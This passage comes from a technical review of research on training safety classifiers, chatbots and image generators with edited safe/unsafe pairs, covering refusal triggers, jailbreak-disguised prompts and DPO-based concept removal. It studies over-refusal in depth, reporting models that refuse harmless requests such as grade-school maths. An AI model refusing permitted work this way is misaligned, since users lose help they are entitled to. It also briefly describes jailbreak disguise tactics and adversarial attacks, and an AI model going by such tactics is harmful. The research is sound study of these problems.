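The paper's overall scores are slightly lower than the plain averages of the five columns, but the order is the same. Edited pairs gave better results than the original data for every policy. But compared with no training, they raised the overall score by less than one point and lowered the scores for two of the five policies. The model trained on pairs also had an advantage on the test, because the same editing method produced both its training data and the test.

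The models could easily rank differently on an independent test. Training on the original LlavaGuard data raised the model's score on UnsafeBench from 41.7 to 62.4, but the paper gives no UnsafeBench score for the model trained on pairs. It also doesn't say whether the two training sets were the same size.

### Adding hazards to ordinary rooms

Editors refuse less often when asked to add a hazard like a metal bowl in a microwave. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to train a guard model for household robots. The guard receives a photograph of a room and an instruction, and predicts whether carrying out the instruction would be dangerous. Heating food in the microwave is safe in a ceramic bowl but not in a metal one, so neither the instruction nor the microwave is a hazard by itself.

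Given a real photograph of a room, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes an ordinary instruction and two editing plans, one that makes the instruction dangerous to follow and one that keeps it safe. An image editor carries out both plans. Another model then rejects distorted pictures, checks that the dangerous scene is dangerous and looks for leftover risks in the safe one. The dataset has 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones, so at least 44% of the unsafe scenes have no safe counterpart of their own.

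Lu and colleagues take some care to remove giveaways. The instruction must not mention the hazard, so it may refer to the plate next to the sink but not to the dirty plate. The editor may not add warning signs to the picture. When both scenes in a pair are edited, traces of the editor appear under both labels. In SafetyPairs, they can appear only under the safe label, because the unsafe pictures are all unedited. But sometimes the safe plan requires no change, so the safe picture is the original photograph. From those pairs, the guard could learn that signs of editing mean danger.

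The guards are versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On a separate test set of 512 unsafe and 272 safe scenes, the larger model caught 91.0% of hazards after training, up from 67.6% before, and its false positive rate fell from 32.6% to 13.1%. The rates of missed hazards and false positives also fell on two public benchmarks made by other groups. On SafeAgentBench, which uses simulated rooms, the share of hazards the larger model caught rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, and its false positive rate fell from 43.7% to 30.7%.

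This improvement could have several causes, because the training involved much more than labeled pairs. The guard was also trained to reason in four steps and to draw boxes around the objects it would handle and any background objects that could cause harm. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts and explanations and for accurate boxes. Lu and colleagues didn't train a version without the safe counterparts, but they did train the smaller model without the rewards for accurate boxes.

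| Smaller model | Hazards caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.7% | 29.3% |
| Trained without rewards for accurate boxes | 91.0% | 42.4% |
| Trained with all rewards | 90.0% | 22.0% |
| Untrained, but given the correct boxes | 84.7% | 22.8% |

Without the rewards for accurate boxes, the model raised more false alarms than it had before training, so the safe counterparts in its training data evidently weren't enough to prevent the increase. Unsafe scenes make up 64% of the data, which may have pushed the model towards calling scenes dangerous. Showing the untrained model the locations of the relevant objects reduced false alarms almost as much as the full training did. In cluttered rooms, much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the objects that matter, and a pair indicates their locations only indirectly.

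## Can edited prompts teach a model what to refuse and what to answer?

A chatbot trained to answer harmful prompts after the harmful content has been edited out refuses far fewer harmless requests, but it usually answers a few more harmful ones. Most experiments on refusal training show this trade-off, whether they use these edited prompts or harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Training on the two kinds of prompt seems to correct different mistakes.

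### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception is harmful, but the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless. Refusal training links the refusal to the whole prompt, so the model may start to refuse other requests that contain these phrases. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

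Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusals spread in this way. (This is a different group from the one behind *HomeGuard*.) When a model trains on a prompt *x* paired with a refusal, the probability that it refuses another prompt *x*′ rises roughly in proportion to

*K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*z*(*x*′) · ∇*z*(*x*)ᵀ

Here *z*(*x*) lists the model's scores for each possible first token of its reply, and ∇*z*(*x*) describes how those scores change with the model's parameters. *K* is large when changing the parameters to make "Sorry" more likely on one prompt also makes it more likely on the other.

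Lu and colleagues measured *K* on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. *K* was high between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones that sound harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it. A model that learns to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" therefore also becomes more likely to refuse a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

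Training on an edited prompt paired with a helpful answer counteracts this by making refusals less likely on the edited prompt and, through *K*, on other harmless prompts with similar wording. Refusals also become less likely on the harmful original, because its wording is similar too. Some loss of safety is to be expected until the model learns to rely on what differs between the two prompts.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

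The best-known test is XSTest, which includes 250 handwritten safe prompts, such as the question about killing a Python process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, including a subset of especially hard ones. A language model generated the prompts from toxic words, and other models checked them. The over-refusal rate is the share of these harmless prompts that a model refuses. Researchers also have to test harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

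The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", as Xue and colleagues do. This misses evasive replies that don't use them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead has a language model sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. When Lu and colleagues compared a phrase filter with two language-model judges, the results were usually within ten percentage points of each other.

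The older over-refusal tests are becoming too easy for current chatbots. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tried six models on them and found the tests close to saturated. The training experiments below mostly use small open models, which still have much room to improve.

### Training on prompts built from the triggers

To find the triggers, Xue and colleagues have GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful prompt. GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt to remove the harm, keeping those events and changing as little as possible. For example, it turned the filing-cabinet burglary into a request for legal access. The researchers submit each rewrite to GPT-4o and start again if it refuses. This check should catch some rewrites that are still harmful, but it also discards harmless ones that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, and those might be the most useful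 examples.

The researchers first tested whether the triggers cause refusals, using a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed. After training on refusals alone, the model refused every trigger, compared with 4% before. This is weak evidence, because a model that only sees refusals may refuse almost anything. A more informative test gave harmless examples 80% of the weight in training. The model then refused 71% of the triggers but only 45% of looser rewrites, such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

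Xue and colleagues then compared training on 248 harmless prompts built from the triggers with training on about 22,000 harmless general instructions from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts refused on four tests and the percentage of harmful prompts answered on two. Koala contains ordinary dialogue, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems.

| Model and harmless training data | Koala, refused | JailbreakBench harmless prompts, refused | OR-Bench hard prompts, refused | GSM8K, refused | SORRY-Bench, harmful answered | HEx-PHI, harmful answered |
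|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | 5.0 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 0 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 57.2 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3, edited prompts | 21.1 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 0 | 90.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 43.3 | 90.0 | 99.6 | 30.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, edited prompts | 15.0 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

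The edited prompts led to far fewer refusals than Alpaca did, with about a hundredth of the data. But the models also answered more of the harmful prompts in all three test sets, with every training method in the paper. The increase was largest with reinforcement learning, where the share of SORRY-Bench prompts answered rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

In Xue and colleagues' table, refusals never fell below their level before safety training, and they returned to that level only for Qwen2.5 on maths. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the method reduces refusals to below that level.

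The Alpaca models are also an unusually weak baseline. A chatbot that refuses 96% of grade-school maths problems barely distinguishes between requests. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it refused 41% of their OR-Bench prompts, compared with the 59% that Xue and colleagues report with edited prompts. The two set-ups differ, but a better-tuned mix of ordinary data would probably have narrowed the gap between the baseline and the edited prompts. Xue and colleagues also didn't combine the edited prompts with Alpaca, although pairs worked best alongside ordinary examples in the studies of text and image classifiers.

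Their comparison of closer and looser edits is better evidence that similarity matters. Llama 3 was most helpful but least safe when trained on the closest edits. Its refusals on Koala rose from 21% with those edits to 55% with rewrites that could drop one detail from the trigger, and to 60% with still looser rewrites. The share of SORRY-Bench prompts it answered fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

### Harmless prompts that only sound dangerous

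Some datasets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in general but aren't edits of any particular prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced one such dataset, WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 prompts with responses. The prompts fall into four groups: plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless. The disguises are jailbreak tactics, such as opening with a content warning, that the researchers collected from real chat logs.

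GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's roughly 50,000 plain harmless prompts. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a similar dataset for training a guard model, for which GPT-4 wrote prompts modelled on XSTest's categories and safe questions about sensitive topics. WildJailbreak's other harmless group contains about 79,000 prompts, made by adding jailbreak tactics to harmless requests. These teach the model that a suspicious format doesn't make a request harmful.

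*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that models need all four groups to refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured what the disguised harmless prompts contribute. They had two Llama models answer each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts 64 times and kept the prompts on which each model sometimes failed. They trained each model on the harder half of its prompts, paired with its own safe replies. In a second version, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of disguised harmless ones, paired with helpful answers.

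| Model and training | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
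| Harmful prompts only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

Adding the harmless prompts reversed part of the over-refusal, but attacks succeeded two to three percentage points more often. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the harder half, adding harmless prompts reduced refusals further but let through more attacks. On a second set of attacks, 4.4% succeeded against the larger model trained this way, up from 3.2% before training. The researchers did not test mixing the harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones, so some of the benefit may come from adding harmless data of any kind.

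CoCoNot, another dataset from 2024, has a contrast set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Lu and colleagues say that GPT-4 expanded handwritten examples into the 379 test prompts, and that both language models and people verified them. They use CoCoNot to test their own training method.

### Separating the two kinds of prompt inside the model

Lu and colleagues try to reduce *K* between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts before refusal training begins. They take 250 safe prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another collection, and train the model to give the two groups different activations at a middle layer. For each prompt, their main objective, called Circle loss, works out to

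loss = log(1 + Σ exp(16·[0.75 − *s*]²) · Σ exp(16·[*s* − 0.25]²))

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the activations of two prompts, and a bracket counts as zero if its value is negative. The first sum covers prompts of the same class and grows when their similarity is below 0.75. The second covers prompts of opposite classes and grows when their similarity is above 0.25. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.9 add about 860 to the second sum, while a pair at 0.5 adds only 2.7. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model confuses most.

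This stage takes less than a minute on a GPU. Ordinary safety training follows, with 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For comparison, Lu and colleagues added the XSTest prompts directly to the ordinary training data. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts the models answered on three tests and the percentage of safe replies to 938 harmful prompts.

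| Model and training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary | 73 | 88 | 72 | 72 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 75 | 90 | 69 | 77 |
| With the contrastive stage | 98 | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 66 | 87 | 34 | 95 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 74 | 89 | 53 | 95 |
| With the contrastive stage | 93 | 96 | 71 | 94 |
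| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 79 | 94 | 59 | 93 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 84 | 96 | 59 | 91 |
| With the contrastive stage | 93 | 99 | 85 | 91 |

Harmful compliance hardly rose here. Compared with ordinary training, the share of safe replies rose by nine points for the smallest model and fell by one or two points for the others. The XSTest scores are inflated because the models trained on those prompts, but scores also improved on CoCoNot and OR-Bench. The smallest model's OR-Bench score is uncertain because the paper reports it as 83% in the main results and 93% in a follow-up experiment with the same settings.

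The contrastive stage also had side effects. Llama 3's score on a science test fell from 56% to 51%, and a language-model judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinarily trained version only 46% of the time.

The harmful and harmless prompts in this experiment came from unrelated collections, so the model could have distinguished them partly by topic or style. Edited pairs would remove many of those differences, but their activations might be harder to separate. Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

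### Edited counterparts correct a different mistake

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) study a narrower policy, under which a chatbot should refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. When they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 manipulative prompts, its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9% to 85%. But its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%, even though few of those prompts involve political persuasion.

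To teach the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, researchers had a language model turn harmful training prompts into pairs of new prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. In one published pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a refugee policy. The harmful one asks the chatbot to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation.

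These counterparts are much looser than minimal edits. In both published pairs, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is an instruction. This off-target change could teach a model to answer questions and refuse instructions. One of the harmless questions also refers to a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened, so a good answer would have to correct the user.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model on about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts. They penalised it for moving away from the original model's word probabilities, rather than having it imitate a fixed answer. On 1,539 new pairs, adding the counterparts reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2% (about 443 fewer), but also reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7% (about 64 fewer).

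A second comparison used longer training and a slightly different version of the counterparts. It also included a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. All the models had already been trained on 5,000 general harmless examples.

| Model | Harmless counterparts refused | Harmful counterparts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe replies on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
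| Qwen3-8B, without counterparts | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with counterparts | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, without counterparts | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, with counterparts | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

Training on general harmless examples evidently wasn't enough to stop the models from refusing factual political questions, but adding the counterparts largely was. However, the same method produced the training and test counterparts, which probably makes the result look better than it is. The counterparts also didn't improve results on XSTest, where the usual problem is an alarming word in an innocent sentence.

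To address that problem, López-Ávila and colleagues made a separate set of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding language, such as "shoot" in a question about a video game. Training on these prompts sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. According to the paper's text, unsafe replies fell, but according to a figure caption, they rose from near zero. A rise seems more likely, because training on refusals alone had already cut unsafe replies to 0.14% in another version of the experiment.

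Training on the model's own helpful answers instead of answers from an outside dataset reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a small increase in unsafe replies.

### When the purpose is unclear

A user might ask how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. They may have lost the key, or they may be trying to get into someone else's cabinet. An editor can write a clearly innocent version of the question and a clearly criminal one, but neither shows how a chatbot should respond to the original.

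*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a test for such cases, with 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set states the same task with a harmless purpose, a malicious purpose, and a purpose that could be either, and adds four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions matched in task and level of detail. Four people then reviewed the sets and judged 97.8% of the ambiguous prompts to be truly ambiguous.

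The researchers tested 20 language models and scored each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1, giving unsafe replies a zero. This scoring resembles the reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The average score across models and purposes was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56. Every model gave safe replies to all three versions of a task less often than its average safety would suggest.

Small changes in wording often changed whether the models replied safely. Across five phrasings of the same ambiguous request, the models gave only safe replies 53% of the time, only unsafe replies 21%, and a mixture 25%. The purpose was equally unclear in all five, which suggests that the models often respond to phrasing.

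Uppaal and colleagues also compared types of reply to the ambiguous prompts. Outright refusals were very rare.

| Type of reply | Share of replies | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Leaving out the steps doesn't always help, because an overview can still reveal a system's weak points. Concrete help with a safer task was much less risky. For the filing cabinet, this might mean explaining how to get a replacement key from the manufacturer. But the table doesn't prove that changing the type of reply would make a reply safe. The models chose which type to give, and they may have given general answers to riskier requests.

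The scores also depend on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded all the replies and was one of the models tested. On ambiguous prompts, its harm ratings differed from those of human raters by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between the human raters.

When a model had given an unsafe reply, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the prompt again and asked how one should respond. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, apparently missing the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited reply or a refusal, even though they had just given unsafe details. More prompts labelled "refuse" or "answer" might help the first group. The second group can already identify the right kind of response and probably needs examples of replies that stay within those limits.

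## What happens when the edited version is trained as the preferred output?

Image generators trained to prefer edited, safe versions of their own unsafe pictures produce far fewer unsafe ones, usually with little loss of quality elsewhere. In text, preference training on two very similar answers can make both less probable, and the model may then give an answer that is worse than either. Edited pairs are informative because they are so similar, but that similarity may also make them risky to use as preference pairs.

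### The preference loss

Preference training usually starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every output *y* a score *r*(*y*), called its reward. It sets the probability that people choose the preferred output *y*⁺ over the rejected output *y*⁻ at

P = σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Developers want a model that earns a high reward without drifting far from the original. Let *p*_ref(*y*) be the probability that the original model gives an output, and *p*_θ(*y*) the probability under the model in training, both for the same prompt. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization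 for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, set out the known solution:

*p*\*(*y*) = *p*_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β·log(*p*\*(*y*)/*p*_ref(*y*)) plus a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and trains the model to make the observed preferences probable:

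loss = −log σ(*m*), with *m* = β·log(*p*_θ(*y*⁺)/*p*_ref(*y*⁺)) − β·log(*p*_θ(*y*⁻)/*p*_ref(*y*⁻))

The margin *m* measures how much the model has shifted towards the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · (1 − σ(*m*)) · [∇log *p*_θ(*y*⁺) − ∇log *p*_θ(*y*⁻)]

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The steps shrink as the margin grows.

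### What the model learns from an edited pair

The effect of editing is easiest to see with a linear reward, *r*(*y*) = *w*·*f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) lists the features of an output and *w* their weights. With a learning rate of η, one step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weights by

η · (1 − P) · [*f*(*y*⁺) − *f*(*y*⁻)]

The update is proportional to the difference between the two outputs. The table shows the update for the classroom picture in which a pencil replaces a cigarette. The feature values are invented, the weights start at zero, and η = 1.

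| Feature | Original (rejected) | Edited (preferred) | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Pencil | 0 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Child | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth texture left by the editor | 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

Suppose an image shows a child with a cigarette in a classroom, and an edit replaces the cigarette with a pencil but leaves a smooth texture. When the edited version is trained as the preferred output, the effects of the child and the classroom cancel because both versions contain them. But training rewards the pencil as strongly as it penalises the cigarette, and it also rewards the smooth texture.

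Changes gain weight in the reward when they recur across many pairs. Pencils that replace cigarettes in one pair out of a hundred gain little, but if every edited picture has the same smooth texture, the texture's weight keeps growing, and a generator trained on this reward may draw smoother pictures for any prompt. Off-target changes also mislead classifiers, but in preference training they alter what the model produces. A hazard that the editor leaves in both pictures cancels out, as the classroom does, so training doesn't discourage it.

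### Direct Unlearning Optimization

Park and colleagues applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Earlier methods for removing unsafe content mostly trained the generator to treat an unsafe prompt as if it were safe. Users could get around this with different wording, so Park and colleagues trained on pictures instead.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, trained to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To make a pair, the researchers first have the model generate an unsafe picture, for example from the prompt "naked". They then add noise until the picture is 75% of the way to pure noise, and have the model remove it while steering away from "naked" and towards "dressed". The noise destroys the fine detail but leaves the coarse layout, so the new picture resembles the old one.

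They made 256 pairs for nudity and checked them with a nudity detector. If the unsafe picture had no nudity or the safe one still had some, they generated it again. For violence they made 64 pairs each for blood, suffering, guns and horror, and the paper describes no such check for these. The violence edits are also less precise. The safe version of "a man, suffering" was generated from the prompt "a man, enjoying", so the generator may learn to produce cheerful faces as well as to avoid suffering.

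A simpler way to make pairs is to replace the unsafe word in the prompt and generate a new image. Park and colleagues found that this often changed unrelated parts of the image. In their example, a generator trained only to avoid an image of a naked woman in a forest could also lose the ability to draw women or forests. A safe counterpart prevents this only if it also shows the woman and the forest. If the new prompt produces a different person in a different place, the generator learns those differences along with the clothing. The paper supports this argument with example images, but its ablations don't include a generator trained on word-swapped pairs.

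### Why the generator needed an extra term

A diffusion model's exact probability for a picture is impractical to compute, so the image version of DPO uses denoising errors instead. Let *E*_θ(*y*) be the squared error when the model in training estimates the noise in a noisy copy of picture *y*, and *E*_ref(*y*) the same error for the original model. With constants absorbed into β, the loss is

loss = −log σ(−β · {[*E*_θ(*y*⁺) − *E*_ref(*y*⁺)] − [*E*_θ(*y*⁻) − *E*_ref(*y*⁻)]})

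The model can lower this loss by getting better at denoising the safe picture or worse at denoising the unsafe one. There are many ways to get worse, and most of them damage other pictures too. Park and colleagues found that the penalty built into DPO didn't prevent this damage, so they added a second term:

λ · ‖ε_θ(*x*_T) − ε_ref(*x*_T)‖²

Here *x*_T is pure noise, ε is each model's estimate of the noise, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term keeps the model's first denoising step close to the original model's. The researchers apply it only to pure noise because a similar constraint on partly denoised pictures could preserve the unsafe features they want to remove.

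In the ablation, including the term preserved ordinary pictures much better without weakening the defence much. The difference was largest when β was small. At the same β, the generator's pictures of everyday scenes became unrecognisable without the term but stayed plausible with it.

Another ablation varied the number of pairs from 1 to 1,024. The defence against nudity improved up to 64 pairs and then hardly changed. That is far fewer than the thousands of pairs that probes need, but the generator had to learn only one concept, which it could already draw. Results were similar across four random seeds.

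### How well the defence holds up

Park and colleagues tested the generator with prompts designed to get past its safety training and with attacks that require access to the model's weights. It avoided nudity in nearly 90% of attempts under every kind of attack. Its ordinary pictures stayed about as close to the original model's as the best earlier method's did. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones as a group, rose only slightly, from 13.5 to between 13.6 and 13.7.

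The defence against violence was less complete. It also reduced image quality more at low β, where FID reached 18.3. The researchers suggest that violence is a more abstract and varied concept than nudity.

Under one attack that used the model's weights, the generator often drew corrupted images instead of clothed people. Training had made the unsafe images hard to produce, but the generator didn't reliably draw the safe version instead. Park and colleagues also warn that training may make the generator worse at drawing harmless things that look very similar to the removed concept. They tested this with ketchup and strawberry jam, which resemble blood, and report that the generator could still draw both.

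### Changing the prompt instead of the picture

In *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a prompt around an unsafe concept, then rewrites it without the concept while changing as little else as possible. An image generator makes a separate picture from each prompt. The training set has about 15,700 pairs of prompts covering 723 concepts.

This resembles the word swap that Park and colleagues rejected, and the two pictures can differ in more than the hazard. One possible reason it works anyway is the number of pairs. In the linear model, changes that vary at random from pair to pair largely cancel over a set of that size. But the paper's test of dataset size gives this explanation little support, since the share of unsafe pictures was 10% with a tenth of the data, 17% with half, and 7% with all of it.

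Training uses each pair twice, teaching the generator to prefer the safe picture both for the unsafe prompt and for the safe one. Training with only the unsafe prompt would mainly teach it to ignore part of what users ask for.

Liu and colleagues also tested other pictures as the preferred output. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated unsafe pictures for unsafe prompts, and two measures of quality on ordinary prompts.

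| Preferred picture | Unsafe pictures | FID (lower is better) | Match with prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe picture with a warning sign on top | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Safe counterpart, first comparison only | 16% | 74.8 | 30.8 |
| Safe counterpart, both comparisons | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

This is the most direct evidence that the edited version makes a good preferred output. A black image, the visual equivalent of a flat refusal, left three times as many unsafe pictures as the safe counterpart and damaged quality more. The warning sign preserved quality slightly better than the safe counterpart but removed less of the unsafe content. That fits the linear model, since the parts the sign doesn't cover are the same in both pictures and cancel out.

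Liu and colleagues got some of the improvement by training a small set of added weights for each of seven categories, such as hate and violence, and then merging the seven sets. When they trained a single set on all the categories, 16% to 22% of pictures in each category were still unsafe. On prompts that people had written for two other collections, the merged version reduced the unsafe share from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. Under four kinds of adversarial attack, the unsafe share was 7% to 12%, compared with 43% to 67% without safety training.

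### Redrawing from a cleaned caption

Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, criticize Direct Unlearning Optimization because an edit that keeps the layout can put clothes on a person but can't easily remove a painter's style, which affects the whole picture. In their method, Visual Contrast Exploitation, the generator draws pictures of the unwanted concept, and a vision-language model describes everything in them, identifies the unwanted elements and writes a new caption without them. The generator then draws the preferred picture from that caption. The two pictures share the subject matter in the caption, but not necessarily the composition.

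Han and colleagues trained LlamaGen, which generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Training with ordinary DPO collapsed. They attribute this to summing log-probabilities over all of an image's tokens, and they fixed it by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. When both images have the same number of tokens, this is equivalent to using a smaller β, so the collapse may be due more to the choice of β than to DPO itself. They also randomly dropped words from the prompts during training so that the generator would rely less on particular phrasings.

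To test the value of matching content, they replaced the preferred pictures with ones drawn from an empty prompt. After they removed Rembrandt's style, the score for how well pictures matched prompts for other artists was 26.9 with matched pairs and 24.6 with unmatched ones. After they removed Andy Warhol's, the scores were 26.9 and 25.2. The main benefit of matching here was that the model still followed prompts for other artists well. Matching did not consistently improve the removal itself, since training on unmatched pairs removed more of Rembrandt's style and almost as much of Warhol's.

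On a standard set of risky prompts, the full method cut a detector's count of exposed body parts from 269 to 46. The best competing method reached 47 but left more female nudity.

### Strict filtering without a rejected picture

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) put more effort into checking their pairs in *Beyond the Safety Tax*. A language model changes only the offending phrases in an unsafe prompt, and the image generator draws several candidates from the safe version. Automatic detectors discard unsafe candidates, and a vision-language model discards those missing harmless content that the safe prompt asked for. Human reviewers then judge whether the image is an ideal safe version of what the unsafe prompt asked for. Because they compare the image only with that prompt, its layout can still differ from that of the unsafe image.

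The resulting system, SafePatch, doesn't use a preference loss. It leaves the generator unchanged and trains an added module to correct the generator's noise estimates:

loss = ‖ε − ε_ref(unsafe prompt) − *S*(unsafe prompt, instruction)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the safe picture, ε_ref is the generator's estimate of that noise, and *S* is the module's correction. The instruction is a short direction such as "Add clothes to the person." The module learns only the difference between the generator's estimate and the added noise. Because the loss has no rejected picture, training can't succeed merely by making unsafe pictures less likely.

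SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe pictures on the same set of risky prompts from 27% to 7%, compared with 11% for the best competing method. Quality on everyday scenes hardly changed. SafePatch also resisted adversarial prompts better than most alternatives, although 24% of those aimed at violence still succeeded, down from 96%. Meng and colleagues varied the size of the training set but not the filters, so it is unknown how much strict matching contributed.

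### Changing the action and keeping the objects

All of these methods may penalise an object that is dangerous only in some scenes. If the safe version of a stabbing has no knife, the generator may learn to avoid knives and later draw a cook cutting vegetables with bare hands. *From Concepts to Interactions* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing what people do with the object. In one pair of prompts, a man and a woman stand in a kitchen with a loaf of bread. The man stabs the woman with a knife in the unsafe prompt and slices the bread with it in the safe one. Both prompts include the knife, so they differ only in how he uses it.

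Gong and colleagues also leave the generator unchanged and train an added module. The module first learns to give the harmful relation a risk score at least 0.3 higher than the harmless one. It then learns to shift the generator's prediction for the unsafe prompt towards the generator's prediction for the safe prompt, given the same noisy image. Using the same noisy image keeps the rest of the scene more constant than comparing two finished images would.

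On FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, the method had the lowest unsafe share in 10 of 12 tests. But violence remains difficult, and its unsafe share on ordinary risky prompts fell only from 65.5% to 34.8%. In videos from the generator Wan2.2, the share of frames with nudity fell from 59% to 21%. The ablations vary how the module represents and suppresses relations, but not the kind of pair, so they don't show how much keeping the knife contributes.

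### Revised answers in text

For a chatbot, a revised answer is the equivalent of an edited picture. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises its own harmful reply against written principles and then rewrites it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model directly on the rewrites. The later preference stage compared two newly sampled replies rather than a rewrite and its original.

In 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed contrastive revisions, which are closer to edited pairs. A stronger model makes small improvements to a weaker model's answer, and the weaker model learns to prefer the revised version. They wanted to improve answers in general rather than make them safer, but the reasoning is the same: a small revision shows the model which change made the answer better.

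### When the preferred answer becomes less probable

DPO widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, but the preferred answer can still become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and call it likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they mean the same as the preferred one but dangerous if they mean the opposite.

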